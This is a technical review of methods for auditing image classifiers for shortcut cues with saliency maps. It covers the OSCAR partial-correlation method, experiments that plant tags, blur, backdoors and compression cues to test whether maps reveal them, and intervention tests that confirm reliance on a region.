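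1. The auditor trains a reference model for the same task on data balanced for the attribute, and an attribute model on the same images.
2. All three models produce a saliency map for every test image, each for the class that the model predicts.
3. The auditor divides each map into regions and averages the saliency in each region.
4. Within each image, the auditor ranks the regions, with 1 for the most salient.
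5. Taking each region's median rank over all the images gives one ranking per model.
6. The auditor then measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's, beyond what the reference model explains.

The regions can be squares of a grid, patches that follow the typical edges in the images, or the parts of an anatomical atlas. Ranking them removes the effect of each map's scale, so a model doesn't look different just because its gradients are larger. But ranking also discards how much the regions differ in saliency. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so many regions may tie for last place, making their order arbitrary.

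The last step needs the reference model because two maps can agree for innocent reasons. For example, both the audited model and the attribute model may rank the middle of the picture highly because that is where the face is. OSCAR corrects for this with a partial correlation. If A is the audited model, S the attribute model and R the reference model, and r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, then

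partial correlation = (r_AS − r_AR × r_SR) / √[(1 − r_AR²) × (1 − r_SR²)]

Suppose the audited and attribute models have a correlation of 0.6. If their correlations with the reference model are 0.7 and 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36), or 0.09, so their similarity to the reference model accounts for almost all of their agreement. If both correlations with the reference model are 0.2, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.04) / 0.96, or 0.58, and similarity to the reference model leaves most of the agreement unexplained.

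A partial correlation doesn't show how much of the audited model's ranking the reference model leaves unexplained. If the two models correlate at 0.99, the reference model accounts for 98% of the variation in the audited model's ranks. The remaining 2% could still correlate at 0.9 with the attribute model. An auditor should also report the three ordinary correlations.

To find out which regions produce the agreement, OSCAR predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's with a straight-line fit, and does the same for the attribute model. The differences between the actual and predicted ranks are called residuals. After rescaling each set of residuals to a standard deviation of 1, which gives z_A and z_S, the contribution of region i is

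contribution(i) = z_A(i) × z_S(i)

The contributions of all n regions add up to n − 1 times the partial correlation. The table gives an invented example of a model that should recognise hair colour. The table's last column shows each contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions.

| Region | Reference rank | Audited rank | Attribute rank | Audited residual | Attribute residual | Share of contributions |
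|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.04 |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| Neck | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.02 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

The partial correlation is 0.94. The mouth contributes most because the audited and attribute models both rank it higher than expected from the reference model. The hair contributes second most because both models rank it lower than expected. A bright spot on a contribution map may therefore mark a region that the audited model ranks lower than expected, so the auditor has to check the signs of the residuals.

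An earlier version of the method had a statistical flaw that the partial correlation avoids. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, subtracted the reference model's ranks from those of both other models and correlated the differences. Because the two differences share a term, three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. The six correlations they found on brain scans ranged from 0.08 to 0.85. Five were significant by the usual test, but only three of the six were significant in a test that allowed for the shared term. One of those three was the correlation of 0.08, perhaps because it is far below 0.5.

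### Results on faces, X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models in which they had planted shortcuts by choosing the training data. To train the audited face model to recognise blond hair, they used 4,975 portraits of blond women and 4,975 of men with other hair colours, but only 25 of blond men and 25 of women with other hair colours. The reference model's training set had 2,500 portraits in each group except blond men, of whom only 1,374 were available. A chest X-ray model's training set had the same group sizes as the audited face model's, with pleural effusion in place of blond hair. For Alzheimer's disease, the training set had 859 brain scans of healthy women and 459 of men with the disease, but only 21 of healthy men and 8 of women with the disease.

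The table gives the partial correlations for Grad-CAM maps. It gives a range where the researchers tried several ways of dividing the image. The last two columns show how well a simple classifier could predict the person's sex from each model's features.

| Images and network | Partial correlation | AUC for sex, audited model | AUC for sex, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
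| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Sex was nearly as easy to read from the balanced models as from the biased ones, except on X-rays with InceptionV3. The balanced and biased models differed much more in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of label and sex, measured on test images balanced for sex. On faces, the biased ResNet50 scored 20.8%, well below chance, and the balanced one scored substantially higher.

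They then made the training data less biased in steps, until the two rare groups made up 40% of the images. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, as expected if the partial correlation tracks reliance on the shortcut. The ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute models changed less. On faces, the contribution maps also changed plausibly, highlighting the lower face when the bias was strong and shifting towards the hair as it weakened. A vision transformer with AttnLRP maps gave similar results.

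On faces, the partial correlation became negative as the bias weakened, while on X-rays it moved towards zero. Achara and colleagues take this to mean that the cues for sex are localised in faces and diffuse in X-rays, where the shadow of breast tissue covers a large area. But they acknowledge that pleural effusion also varies in position, which could blur the reference model's ranking. Two datasets with no independent record of where the cues lie are not enough to show that the sign of the correlation indicates how large an area a cue covers.

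An auditor with a balanced test set and attribute labels can measure worst-group accuracy without saliency maps, and in these experiments that was enough to reveal a problem. OSCAR adds evidence about which regions are involved. It is less suitable as a pass/fail test. Achara and colleagues suggest retraining a model until its correlation falls below a chosen threshold, but they don't say what the threshold should be, and the negative values on faces show that zero is not an obvious target.

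The correlations changed little between retrained copies of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, but for VGG16 and MobileNetV3 their stability depended on the saliency method. They were steadier with LRP for VGG16 and with Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3.

### Correcting the model at test time

If the contribution maps show which regions the shortcut uses, giving those regions less weight inside the network should make its predictions fairer. Achara and colleagues tried this without retraining the network. They computed a second contribution map for the part of the agreement between the audited and reference models that the attribute model doesn't explain, and subtracted it from the first map. Positive values then marked shortcut regions, and negative values marked task regions.

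Just before the final layer, a CNN such as ResNet50 averages each feature over all the cells of its grid. The correction replaces this with a weighted average. If m is the map's value at a cell, scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1, the weight is

weight = 1 − α × m where m is negative, and 1 − β × m elsewhere

When α and β are both 1, a cell with m = −1 counts double and a cell with m = 0.5 counts half. A larger β can make a weight negative, which reverses the effect of the features in that cell.

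As a control, the researchers moved every value on the map by at least half the map's width. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the mean and standard deviation over ten shuffled maps.

| Images and network | No correction | Corrected | Shuffled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% ± 19.8 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% ± 10.9 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% ± 15.0 |
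| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% ± 11.5 |

The improvement for ResNet50 on faces is large, and shuffled maps rarely if ever match it. Changing the weight of those regions changed the model's answers, so this is better evidence that the model relied on them than the correlation is. The result for InceptionV3 on faces is less convincing, since it is only one standard deviation above the average for shuffled maps. The correction made little difference on X-rays. The evidence for effusion appears in different places in different patients, so one map can't suit them all.

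The correction also needs labelled data. Achara and colleagues chose α and β using three quarters of the balanced test images and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, repeating this four times. An auditor with 750 balanced, labelled images could also retrain the final layer on them, which would be a useful comparison.

### Scores and groups for single images

A median over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In August 2026, Achara and colleagues extended the method to single images by leaving out the median. Each image then gets two scores:

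shortcut score = partial correlation of the audited and attribute rankings, given the reference ranking

task score = partial correlation of the audited and reference rankings, given the attribute ranking

In the example with correlations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the shortcut score is 0.09 and the task score is 0.46. When both correlations with the reference model are 0.2, the shortcut score is 0.58 and the task score is 0.10.

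Each score comes with a contribution map. The researchers kept the positive values from both maps and looked for patterns that recurred across images, which they call shortcut groups. To find these patterns, they used k-means, which puts each image in one group, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of several patterns.

A ResNet50 and a vision transformer were trained on each of five biased datasets. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and ISIC2019 contains skin photographs from several collections. The other three were the Camelyon17 tissue images and the face and X-ray datasets used in the OSCAR experiments, here with a weaker bias. In the table, the gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute.

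| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Gap in points, audited model (transformer / ResNet50) | Gap in points, reference model (transformer / ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | sex | 24 / 28 | 7 / 5 |
| CheXpert | pleural effusion | sex | 37 / 41 | 10 / 12 |
| Waterbirds | land or water bird | background | 42 / 24 | 6 / 3 |
| Camelyon17 | tumour | hospital | 32 / 40 | 11 / 28 |
| ISIC2019 | melanoma | image collection | 38 / 25 | 14 / 11 |

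To test whether the groups could help an auditor find errors, Achara and colleagues split the test images in half. They formed eight groups and measured their error rates on one half, then used these rates to rank the images in the other half by risk. Picking a fifth of the images at random would find about 20% of the errors. The table compares the share of errors in the riskiest fifth under the mixture method with the share under a simpler ranking that puts the images with the lowest task scores first.

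| Dataset | Shortcut groups (transformer / ResNet50) | Low task score (transformer / ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 63.5% / 59.3% | 64.8% / 63.5% |
| CheXpert | 57.1% / 40.2% | 60.8% / 43.0% |
| Waterbirds | 48.1% / 73.8% | 46.2% / 79.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4% / 46.2% | 55.3% / 53.6% |
| ISIC2019 | 40.2% / 31.5% | 44.2% / 34.5% |

The groups beat chance in all ten cases, but the task score alone found more errors in nine of them. When the researchers also used negative contributions to form the groups, the groups found slightly more errors than the task score in nine cases. Ranking by the shortcut score found only 17% to 37% of the errors. Differences between the audited model's map and the reference model's were therefore a much better guide to errors than resemblance to the attribute model.

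Part of this success may come simply from cases where the audited and reference models give different answers. In those cases, their maps explain different classes and are less likely to agree. The reference model is usually fairer, so the audited model is often the one that is wrong. An auditor should compare the task score with a ranking based only on whether the two models' answers differ, which needs no maps.

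The contribution maps highlighted plausible regions. On Waterbirds, the bird covered 13.4% of the average image but contained 57.5% of the regions in the top tenth of the task map and 7.9% of those in the top tenth of the shortcut map. On X-rays, the lungs covered 24.1% of the image and contained 39.3% of the top task regions and 10.0% of the top shortcut regions. These figures come from one transformer per dataset. The Waterbirds result is more informative because the researchers knew that the planted cue was in the background.

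Achara and colleagues masked 32 of the 256 squares in each image, choosing those with the highest shortcut contributions, those with the highest task contributions, or a random set. Masking the task regions usually reduced accuracy the most. On Waterbirds, it lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 26.5 points when the group maps guided the masking. If the model relied on the shortcut regions, masking them should have narrowed the gap between groups of images. This happened in only five of the twenty combinations of dataset, network and type of map. In one of these, ResNet50 on X-rays with group maps, the gap narrowed by 5.9 points, but masking random squares narrowed it by 5.7.

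The models may still have used the shortcut. A background or a scanner's colour cast covers far more than an eighth of the image, so enough of the cue may have remained. The masks also make the images look unnatural. On a finer grid, random masking sometimes did more damage than masking the task regions.

The researchers also adjusted the features inside the networks, weakening them in shortcut regions and strengthening them in task regions. With the group maps, this narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, but most of each gap remained. The shuffled control only weakened features and used maps of single images, so it should be compared with weakening that used unshuffled maps of single images. The unshuffled maps did better in all ten cases, though by only half a point on Camelyon17. Repeating the adjustment five times narrowed the gap by 20.3 points for the transformer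 on X-rays, but widened it by 6.2 points for ResNet50.

### What the method assumes

Both versions of the method need a named and labelled attribute, and an attribute model that uses the same cues as the audited model. Suppose the attribute model recognises men by the jaw, while the audited model uses short hair. Their maps would differ, and the partial correlation could be low even though the audited model relies on a cue for sex. The correlation could also be high when the audited model doesn't rely on such a cue, if the two models use different properties of the same region. Achara and colleagues suggest testing candidate attributes one at a time, but each attribute requires a new model and usually new balanced data.

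The audit needs a sound reference model, and balancing the training data for one attribute doesn't guarantee one. If the audited and reference models both rely on chest tubes, OSCAR treats the tubes as part of the task. On Camelyon17, the ResNet50 reference model still had a 28-point gap, so it was a poor standard for judging the audited model's 40-point gap. Retraining can also change the results. For ResNet50 on Camelyon17, the share of errors in the riskiest fifth fell from 53.9% to an average of 38.5% with new reference models, but rose to 59.4% with new attribute models. Training several reference models would show how much the result depends on chance.

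OSCAR's median ranks are meaningful only if the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. Cropped faces and chest X-rays nearly meet this condition, and the researchers aligned the brain scans to an atlas. If a tag appears in a different corner each time, no corner will have a high median rank. Scores for single images avoid this problem because all three models receive the same picture, but the problem returns when the auditor groups the images. Achara and colleagues have not measured how much misalignment their methods tolerate.

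The significance test also assumes that regions are independent, which is false for most saliency maps because neighbouring regions usually have similar saliency. Achara and colleagues shuffle the regions 10,000 times and count how often the partial correlation is at least as strong as the one they observed. Cutting a Grad-CAM map from a grid of 49 cells into 256 regions adds no information, but treating those regions as independent lowers the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level to about 0.12. The threshold would be about 0.28 for 49 independent cells, and even the 49 cells are not fully independent.

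Correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 are well above either threshold, so this flaw matters most for models with a weak bias, where an auditor is most likely to be unsure. The researchers also resample the test images to get confidence intervals, but this doesn't account for chance differences in training. A more realistic baseline would replace the audited model with a second reference model, trained on the same balanced data with a different seed. Repeating this with several seeds would show how large a partial correlation can arise between models whose training data doesn't favor the shortcut.

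## How often saliency maps reveal a planted fault

Auditors rarely know what a model relies on, so they can't tell how often its saliency maps mislead them. Researchers can test this by building a fault into a model and checking whether the maps reveal it (a hit), fail to reveal it (a miss), or point to a fault the model doesn't have (a false alarm).

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create faulty models, they added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

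They confirmed each fault with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and ran the model again:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested

If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Computing the score requires no saliency maps. It counts only changed answers, so a "normal" model may still respond slightly to a cue.

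Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They used SSIM to make four comparisons:

- *Known cue:* the faulty model's maps of images with the cue, compared with a mask of the cue. A high value is a hit.
- *Unknown cue:* the faulty model's maps of images without the cue, compared with a normal model's maps of the same images. A high value suggests a miss, since nothing in the maps would alert an auditor.
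- *False alarm:* a normal model's maps of images with the cue, compared with the faulty model's maps of the same images. A high value means that an auditor could mistake the normal model for a faulty one.
- *False alarm against the mask:* a normal model's maps of images with the cue, compared with the mask.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The researchers classed similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

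| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Tag, false alarm against mask | Blur, known | Blur, unknown | Blur, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

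When the tag was in the image, the faulty models' maps resembled the tag's mask moderately or closely, with similarity scores of 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs. The stripes gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise auditors who suspect a visible cue to use images that contain it and compute maps for the class it favours.

Saliency maps failed to reveal blur even when the researchers knew where to look, with known-cue values between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets. The mask may partly explain these low values, because it marks the whole background evenly, while a network might detect blur from a few places where texture is normally sharp. An appendix table gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference.

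The false alarms cast doubt on the hits as well. On dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models matched the tag's mask slightly better (0.76) than those of faulty models (0.71). For the other three methods, the faulty models scored only 0.02 to 0.07 higher. An auditor could not have used these values to tell which model relied on the tag.

SSIM may explain part of this. Where the map and the mask are both black, their similarity is 1, so a blank map would score a little under 0.9 against a tag that covers a tenth of the image. The share of saliency falling on the tag would have been a better measure, because it gives a blank map no credit.

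The researchers also tried to find the cues by automatically splitting images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### What the unknown-cue measure can show

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did not reveal an unknown tag. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between maps from faulty and normal models was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. This could equally mean that the tag had changed the maps greatly.

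To choose between these readings, an auditor needs to know how similar the maps of two normal models are when the models differ only in their seeds. The researchers could have compared them, since they trained five models with different seeds for each condition, but they did not report this comparison. Without it, the measure can't show whether the maps missed the fault. The high value for guided backpropagation doesn't show this either, because its maps follow the edges in a photograph even when a network's weights are random.

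Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that the measure also hardly distinguished ideal maps from pure noise. They constructed the ideal maps to highlight the cue or its usual position whenever a faulty model would use it. The unknown-cue similarity was 0.991 for these maps and 0.996 for the noise.

In contrast, Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise had a similarity below 0.00023. The two groups probably used different settings. SSIM's stabilising constants depend on the range of values set in the software. If that range goes up to 255 but the maps run from 0 to 1, the constants far outweigh the other terms in the formula, and any two maps score close to 1. An auditor can check for this by first comparing two noise images.

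### Can people spot the fault?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. The participants included 51 machine learning researchers and practitioners, and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. The team warned one group in advance that a model might rely on a spurious cue, and gave the other group no warning.

Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a named concept, such as a tag. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

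| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among people who saw only predictions. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the maps made people hesitate but not reject the model. Warning them about spurious cues did not lower the rating further. Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can reveal a tag only if someone has already thought to test for one.

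These medians are coarse. Participants who saw only predictions and were warned rated the faulty model higher than the normal one. The question also combined two judgements, since a participant could notice the cue and still think the model was good enough to use. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect people looking through maps to catch a fault reliably.

### Allowing for differences between seeds

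Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, made the comparison between normal models that the earlier measure lacks. They trained twelve ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and used them as the standard for 24 abnormal models. For each image, they computed

anomaly score = (average distance from the abnormal model's map to the normal models' maps) / (average distance between the normal models' maps)

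The distance was measured with LPIPS, which uses a trained network to approximate how different two pictures look to people. If normal maps are 0.30 apart on average and the abnormal model's map is 0.36 from them, the anomaly score is 0.36/0.30 = 1.2. A method counted as detecting a model if the model's average score over 50 ordinary test images was higher than that of every normal model. Under this rule, a thirteenth normal model would score highest by chance about one time in thirteen.

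The table shows how many models each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM had the same results as Grad-CAM.

| Fault | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to resist tiny adversarial changes | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
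| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Trained with faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The saliency methods revealed the planted fault in almost all of the models in the first three rows. An auditor would have noticed a problem in most of these without maps, because their accuracy on ordinary images was clearly lower. Among the other fourteen models, guided backpropagation revealed the fault in six, integrated gradients in five and Grad-CAM in four.

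The printed class number is the closest of these faults to a source tag. Denain and Steinhardt put it in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. Integrated gradients detected all four models with each of three versions of LPIPS, using test images that had no number on them, so the method can work when the cue is unknown. The backdoor results depended more on the LPIPS version, with guided backpropagation detecting four, one or five of the six backdoored models.

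The researchers then tested whether the maps differed most on the images where a model misbehaved. They mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that had the printed number or the backdoor's trigger, and measured how well the anomaly score separated the two sets. Separation values between 0.4 and 0.6 were indistinguishable from chance. For the printed number, the values were 0.77 to 0.85 with integrated gradients on three of the four models, and 0.53 to 0.55 with Grad-CAM on all four.

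Integrated gradients scored only 0.42 on the model whose training images all had a number. Denain and Steinhardt were surprised that the results did not improve as the cue became more common. One possible explanation is that this model was never trained on an image without a number, so it also behaved abnormally on the ordinary images.

All four saliency methods scored at least 0.94 on backdoors. However, a trigger changes the backdoored model's prediction, so its map was for a different class than the normal models' maps. Comparing the predictions would have identified the same images.

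Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so missing a fault is stronger evidence against a method than detecting one is in its favor. Their normal models differed only in their random seeds. Models in use also differ in design and training settings, which would make an abnormal one harder to pick out. Few auditors have twelve normal models for comparison, and a high anomaly score doesn't identify the fault.

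### A trained classifier in place of a person

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the maps contain information about a fault even if nobody can see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each of three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. They then trained a classifier on integrated gradients maps from 70 models of each kind to tell whether a map came from a faulty or a normal model. They scored the classifier by its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 models, where guessing gives 50%.

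They used two collections of artificial images, one of simple flat shapes and one of rendered solid objects. The "hardest images" in the table did not contain the cue and did not belong to the class it favoured.

| Cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest images | Solid objects, all images | Solid objects, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
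| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The classifier had to recognise faults in models it had not been trained on, so differences between seeds can't explain these results. The classifier also detected the diffuse noise almost as well as the localised cues on solid objects. On the hardest images, Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that a person could use to detect the fault.

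It is unclear what the classifier used. For example, a model that can rely on an easy cue may be more confident, which could change the overall strength of its maps. Such a difference would show that the model's training was unusual, but not which cue it had learned.

### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies disagree partly because they evaluated the maps differently. Adebayo and colleagues relied on people and on a measure of visual similarity. Denain and Steinhardt used a general distance measure that used no information about the faults. The third study used a classifier trained on 70 models with exactly the fault it was meant to detect. The cue was "unknown" only in the sense that no person needed to recognise it. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't train such a classifier, because that requires planting the cue first.

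The studies also set different standards for success. Cardozo and colleagues counted any accuracy above 50% as evidence of information. Denain and Steinhardt required an abnormal model to stand out from all twelve normal ones. In the user study, participants had to be worried enough to reject the model. The kinds of images differed too. Artificial shapes vary much less than X-rays or photographs, so a fault probably leaves a more regular trace in the maps for shapes.

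The findings are compatible because maps can contain reliable traces of a fault that people and general similarity measures miss. In an audit, a person usually reads the maps, and in that case the result for human readers matters most.

An auditor can also plant a fault. If they suspect that hospital tags matter, they can train a copy of the model with a tag added to the images of one class, confirm the fault with the spurious score, and see whether their saliency method reveals it. Denain and Steinhardt call this check "counterauditing". A method that misses the planted tag provides little reassurance about the original model. None of these experiments covers an owner who wants to hide a fault, and such an owner can train a model to give misleading maps.

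### When the cue is missing from the image

A model may treat the absence of a cue as evidence, and the saliency map then has to highlight a region that looks ordinary. Birchfield tested this with a small network that distinguished cats from cars in 32 by 32 pixel photographs. Every car photograph in the training set had a 5 by 5 pixel white square in the top left corner. The model classified 98.0% of test images correctly when they had the square and 63.0% when they did not. A model trained without squares scored 83.5% with the square and 86.5% without it.

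Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of the map fell inside that corner, which covers 2.4% of the image.

| Model | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | with square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with squares on cars | with square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares on cars | without square | 56% | 92% |

The normal model's maps never peaked on the square, so they gave no false alarms like those on the dog photographs. The faulty model's Grad-CAM maps peaked in the corner on 92% of the images where the corner was empty. In Google PAIR's test with watermarked cats, by contrast, very few maps highlighted the empty corner.

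Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's advantage to averaging gradients over the grid, which smooths out noise. But Grad-CAM can highlight an empty corner only if some feature is active there and counts towards the class. This network has two convolutional layers, so each feature still describes a small area near its position. The experiment also used only one network of each kind, and may provide little evidence about deeper ones.

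A cue's influence can move away from its original position in a deep network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran the same network on an image with a cue and on a matching image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the features at the cue's position with those from the cue-free image, and measured

withdrawability = (fall in class score after replacing the features) / (fall in class score after removing the cue from the image)

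If removing a tag lowers the score by 2 points, but replacing the features at its position in a late layer lowers it by only 0.2, the withdrawability is 0.1. Most of the tag's effect must then pass through other positions. Wang and Lu found that the changes caused by a cue began to spread beyond its position in layers where replacement still worked, and that replacement stopped working in later layers. They did not test saliency maps, and one of their main cues, the whole background behind a bird, was not local. But their result suggests that a Grad-CAM map from a late layer could place a tag's influence somewhere other than on the tag.

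Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a case where Grad-CAM did not reveal a missing cue. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such picture, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so an auditor might have concluded that the animal's appearance had caused the error.

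Bacha and George argue that no method can reveal the square if it analyses only the test image, because the square isn't there. Birchfield's result shows that this isn't always true, since a map can sometimes mark where the square would be. Even then, an auditor who didn't know about the square would see only a bright patch over an ordinary corner and couldn't tell from the map what was missing.

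They map the training images instead. They compute how the network's weights would need to change to reduce the error on a test image, and do the same for each training image. The cosine similarity of the two changes is high when learning from the training image would also help with the test image. They then map the training image by taking the gradient of this similarity with respect to its pixels. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps of those images highlighted the square.

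The researchers also tested the method on small everyday photographs. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one more step. On average, this reduced the error on the matching test image by 0.16 more than keeping a random 20% did (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.21). So the maps identify pixels that affect what the network learns. However, the method requires the training images as well as the model's weights.

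### Cues that are everywhere

Some diffuse cues, unlike blur, can't be seen even when someone points them out. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding for use in other tasks. They covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then trained simple classifiers to predict the camera's maker from the embeddings. Guessing among the nine makers would be right 11.1% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every encoder trained to match images with text, and 30% for some of them, so the thin border left uncovered gave some information about the camera.

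This shows that the encoders contain camera information, but not that a model relies on it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested reliance by planting a similar cue. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, which people can barely tell apart, and saved a chosen proportion of the class's training images with that setting. As the proportion rose, the networks' features became worse at identifying objects in ordinary test images but better when the test images had the same link between class and compression, so the networks had learned to use the compression differences.

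Neither study computed saliency maps, but a map of regions is very unlikely to reveal such a cue. As with a colour cast, the map may be brightest on the object even if the model is using compression traces in the object's texture. Occlusion has a further weakness, because covering one patch doesn't remove the compression traces from the others.

The classifier that detected planted noise suggests that maps might still differ statistically, but using such differences would require many models with the same known fault. It is much simpler to resave the test images with different compression and compare the model's outputs.

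Inner layers may also help reveal a planted fault. Stojnić and colleagues found that compression settings became harder to predict from the deeper layers of an ordinarily trained network, but easier in a network trained with a strong link between compression and class. An auditor who finds that they become easier to predict has a reason to test compression directly, even if every saliency map looks sound.

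## Published audits and how they confirmed what the maps suggested

To confirm that a model relies on a region its saliency maps highlight, an auditor usually has to change something and compare the results. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Test | What the auditor does | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | covers or cuts out the suspected region | the model reacts to whatever fills the gap |
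| Insertion | pastes the artefact into images that lack it | the pasted patch has visible edges or brings other content with it |
| Background swap | puts the subject on a different background | the cut-out has unnatural edges or lighting |
| Generated edit | uses an image generator to add or remove a feature | the generator changes other things as well |
| Retraining | trains a new model on images without the cue | the new model differs from the audited one in other ways |
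| Outside data | tests the model on images from another source | the patients, equipment or labels also differ |

Removing and inserting a feature are complementary tests because they have different side effects. Cutting the source tag out of a horse picture might confuse a model just by leaving a hole, but that can't explain why the model classified a picture of a Ferrari as a horse when the tag was added.

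Blanking out a region, as occlusion maps also do, makes the image unlike the training images, and the output may change for that reason alone. A simple control is to blank out random patches of the same size in the same image. If covering a tag lowers the score by 2 points and covering a random patch lowers it by 1.8 on average, the tag's content probably matters little. In the three-model study, random masks sometimes narrowed the gap between groups almost as much as masks over the suspected shortcut.

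### When hiding most of the image changes nothing

An unchanged output can mislead an auditor too. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for very small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to keep its answer. A set S is sufficient if

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average colour, f_c is the probability of class c, and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. To find such a set, the researchers masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced the probability least. The pixels that mattered most to the network therefore survived longest.

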